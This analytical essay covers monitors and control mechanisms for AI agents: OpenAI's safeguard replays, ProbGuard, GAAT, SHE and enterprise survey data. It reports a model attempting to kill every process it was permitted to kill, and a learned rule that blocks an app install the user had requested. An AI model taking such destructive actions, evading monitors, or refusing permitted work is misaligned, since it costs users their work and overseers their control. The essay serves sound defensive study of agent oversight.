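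OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It didn't publish the number of environments, the share of actions caught or the rate of false alarms.

The replays also weren't exact copies, because the model's behaviour is partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly. The model didn't necessarily attempt the same action again, so a replay could go well because of the safeguards or by chance, and it's hard to tell which from a small set of replays.

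The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out and nothing happened. "Low severity" is a fair rating of the effect, but it seems too lenient for the attempt, and attempts matter more when a monitor is meant to pause a session before harm occurs.

OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. But it had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, so the improvement may not be due to the monitor. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A false alarm at midnight could make a user lose a whole night's work, whereas an agent can often recover from one wrongly refused action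 by trying something else.

A monitor could pause a session earlier if it could predict where the session was going. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) makes such predictions from recorded runs. It reduces each recorded moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts leads to another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, or about 17%. From these counts, the monitor estimates the chance that the current run will stay safe, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

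In household tasks, prompting the agent again when the estimate was too low reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. The method should work best when experts can list the relevant facts in advance. That seems feasible for a kitchen, but it's harder to imagine which facts would describe a coding agent's work over several days.

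### Letting records trigger enforcement

Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, connect telemetry directly to enforcement. Their system, GAAT, is for groups of agents that pass work to one another. Each operation produces a signed record that includes how sensitive the data is, which jurisdiction's rules apply and which agents have handled it. Software compares the record with 25 policies and chooses one of five responses, numbered 0 to 4: allow, alert, flag, redirect or quarantine. Repeated violations lead to a stronger response:

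level = min(4, b + ⌊H/k⌋)

Here b is the starting level for this violation, H is the agent's number of recent violations, and k is how many of those violations it takes to raise the level by one. If b is 1 and k is 2, an agent with four recent violations gets level 3, so the system redirects the operation. At level 4, the system cancels the agent's access to tools and blocks its network connections.

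The record of earlier handling matters when agents together break a rule that none of them breaks alone. Suppose an order agent passes a European customer's details to a shipping agent, which forwards them to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on the first transfer finds nothing wrong, and a check on the second may not show where the data came from. A record of both transfers reveals the violation.

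Pathak and Jain tested GAAT on five agents that handled online orders, one of which they had misconfigured. In each of ten runs, they generated 500 synthetic operations and inserted 25 violations. These were of four types: missing consent, bias above a set limit, data in the wrong jurisdiction and unauthorised access. They gave the same operations to four other systems:

| System | How it works | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly stopped |
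|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry with a Langfuse dashboard | Displays records, with no automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar | Checks authorisation rules | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Checks what enters and leaves each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | Holds each request while it checks the policy | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | Uses telemetry to trigger enforcement | 98.3% | 0.9% |

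GAAT's advantage in the table seems to come from better information rather than from using telemetry instead of a gate. Of the five systems, only GAAT received a record of which agents had handled the data. When Pathak and Jain removed the added context from GAAT, it missed 12.4% of violations, slightly more than the gateway's 10.6%. A gateway with the same information might do just as well as GAAT.

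It's also unclear how many of the "prevented" violations GAAT stopped in time. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented if the system blocks it before the operation finishes, but the median response came 127 milliseconds after the recorded operation ended. A response that late could still stop a longer task that includes the operation, but not a deletion that had already finished. The dashboard's 27.1% is puzzling for the same reason, since the dashboard took 15 seconds to detect violations and couldn't block anything automatically. Until somebody tests this directly, an operator whose agents take quick, irreversible actions should probably treat GAAT as a way to contain harm.

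The 98.3% figure comes from a test on 250 synthetic violations, of which GAAT missed about four. Pathak and Jain inserted known patterns of just four types, which suit a system that checks labelled data against fixed rules, so the 250 were not a random sample of real violations. Even in a random sample, four misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. It is hard to tell from this test how GAAT would handle an agent that misunderstood its instructions and deleted the wrong bucket.

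Pathak and Jain also report 99.7% prevention on 12,000 traces from 48 hours of operation, with no violations inserted. But they count about 37 violations that got through, which is 0.3% of all 12,000 traces, so the percentage seems to include traces with nothing to prevent. If 5% of the traces contained a violation, as in the synthetic test, GAAT would have prevented about 94% of the violations.

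This kind of enforcement also depends on receiving the agent's records. In a separate test, GAAT detected 92.3% of cases where an agent's records were missing. Pathak and Jain acknowledge that they don't know how well the system would work against an agent that adapted to it.

### Turning records into rules

A company can also use recorded incidents to write new rules for what its gate should refuse. It still has to contain or repair the incident that prompted a rule, but the rule can prevent later incidents of the same type if the gate holds the action and recognises it.

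To test their reviewer, Gomes and McPeak reduced about 12 hours of recorded sessions at Cursor to 6,122 labelled examples. They added synthetic examples of serious harm, which was too rare in the recordings. They also ran each case several times. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that the policy was unclear and tightened it.

Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, automate much of this process. Their system protects an agent with general instructions, a set of rules, a memory of unsolved failures and a policy for using tools. After each round of test tasks, a language model reads the failures, decides which of these four parts was responsible and proposes a limited change to it. If S is the safety score and U is the score for useful work, the system keeps a change only when

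S(new) > S(best) and U(new) ≥ U(best)

In one test, the user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on a phone. The agent searched for apps and tried to install one. An existing tool policy blocked the installation, but the benchmark still counted the attempt as unsafe. The system then learned a rule that lets the agent recommend apps and point to the official store but not install anything.

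That rule might suit some companies, but the user had asked for a download. Where people want an agent to install apps, the rule would wrongly block them every time. This is a good reason to have a person read learned rules before the gate uses them.

On 185 tasks the system hadn't learned from, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 8.6% to 5.5% after 20 rounds, and the score for useful work under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. Without a defence, 34.6% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from the rules Qu and colleagues started with. GPT-5.5 both proposed the changes and judged the results, which may have favoured rules that suited its own judgement. A test on a different benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, is more convincing, and the harm score there fell from 19.8% to 9.8%.

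### When holding is worth its cost

Holding an action is most valuable when the harm would be large and a late response could save little of it. Let p be the chance that an action is unsafe and h the harm it would do. An inline check catches a share ci of unsafe actions and an out-of-band monitor catches a share co, but a late response can save only a share s of the harm. On average, holding saves p × h × ci per action and watching saves p × h × co × s. Holding is therefore worth its cost when

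p × h × (ci − co × s) > D + W

where D is the cost of the delay per action and W is the average cost of wrong refusals per action.

All the numbers in this illustration are invented:

| | Deleting a bucket with no backup | Editing a draft with saved versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is unsafe (p) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Harm (h) | $50,000 | $50 |
| Share caught inline (ci) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
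| Share caught out-of-band (co) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of harm a late response can save (s) | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Benefit of holding over watching, per action | $3.20 | −$0.0004 |

Suppose a 3-second delay costs 5 cents of an engineer's time, and one action in 250 is wrongly refused at a cost of $5, which adds 2 cents per action. The company should hold the deletion, because the $3.20 benefit is far more than the 7-cent cost. For the draft, watching would be better even if holding cost nothing, since the later monitor catches more and people can repair nearly everything. If a late response prevents only 20% of the harm, holding is worth its cost when the harm exceeds about $1,100.

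A company can keep watching whether or not it adds the gate, although the formula treats holding and watching as alternatives. If it keeps watching and the two monitors make independent errors, adding the gate is worth p × h × ci × (1 − co × s). That is $3.36 for the deletion and $0.0004 for the draft, so neither decision changes.

In practice the errors may well be correlated, especially if both monitors use similar models. The later monitor might then miss many of the same actions as the gate, and the two together would protect the company less than their separate error rates suggest. The formula also leaves out deterrence, such as an employee deciding not to misuse an agent because a gate would check the request. The hardest number to estimate is probably p, since a company may never have had the incident it is trying to prevent, and an attacker can make unsafe requests much more common.

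### What companies say they do

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about their organisations' agents. In the announcement of the results, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 38% said that agents need human approval before acting beyond their permitted scope. Another 24% said they only log such actions, and 11% said they block them automatically. The announcement doesn't account for the other 27%.

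In the most common arrangement, reported by 53% of organisations, agents handle low-risk tasks alone and people review higher-risk actions. Another 13% reported fully autonomous agents. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) also found that 59% of organisations monitor agents only periodically. A company can't hold an action for exceeding an agent's scope unless something detects this before the action runs, so some of the 38% may have an approval rule that their software doesn't enforce.

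Respondents described their own systems, and nobody tested those systems. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, found that detecting and responding to agent incidents takes hours or even days. If that is typical, s will be low for any effect that spreads quickly, and many of the companies that only log such actions are probably relying on repairs that will come too late.

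In the January survey, 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. A company can't choose which of an agent's actions to pause until it knows the agent exists.
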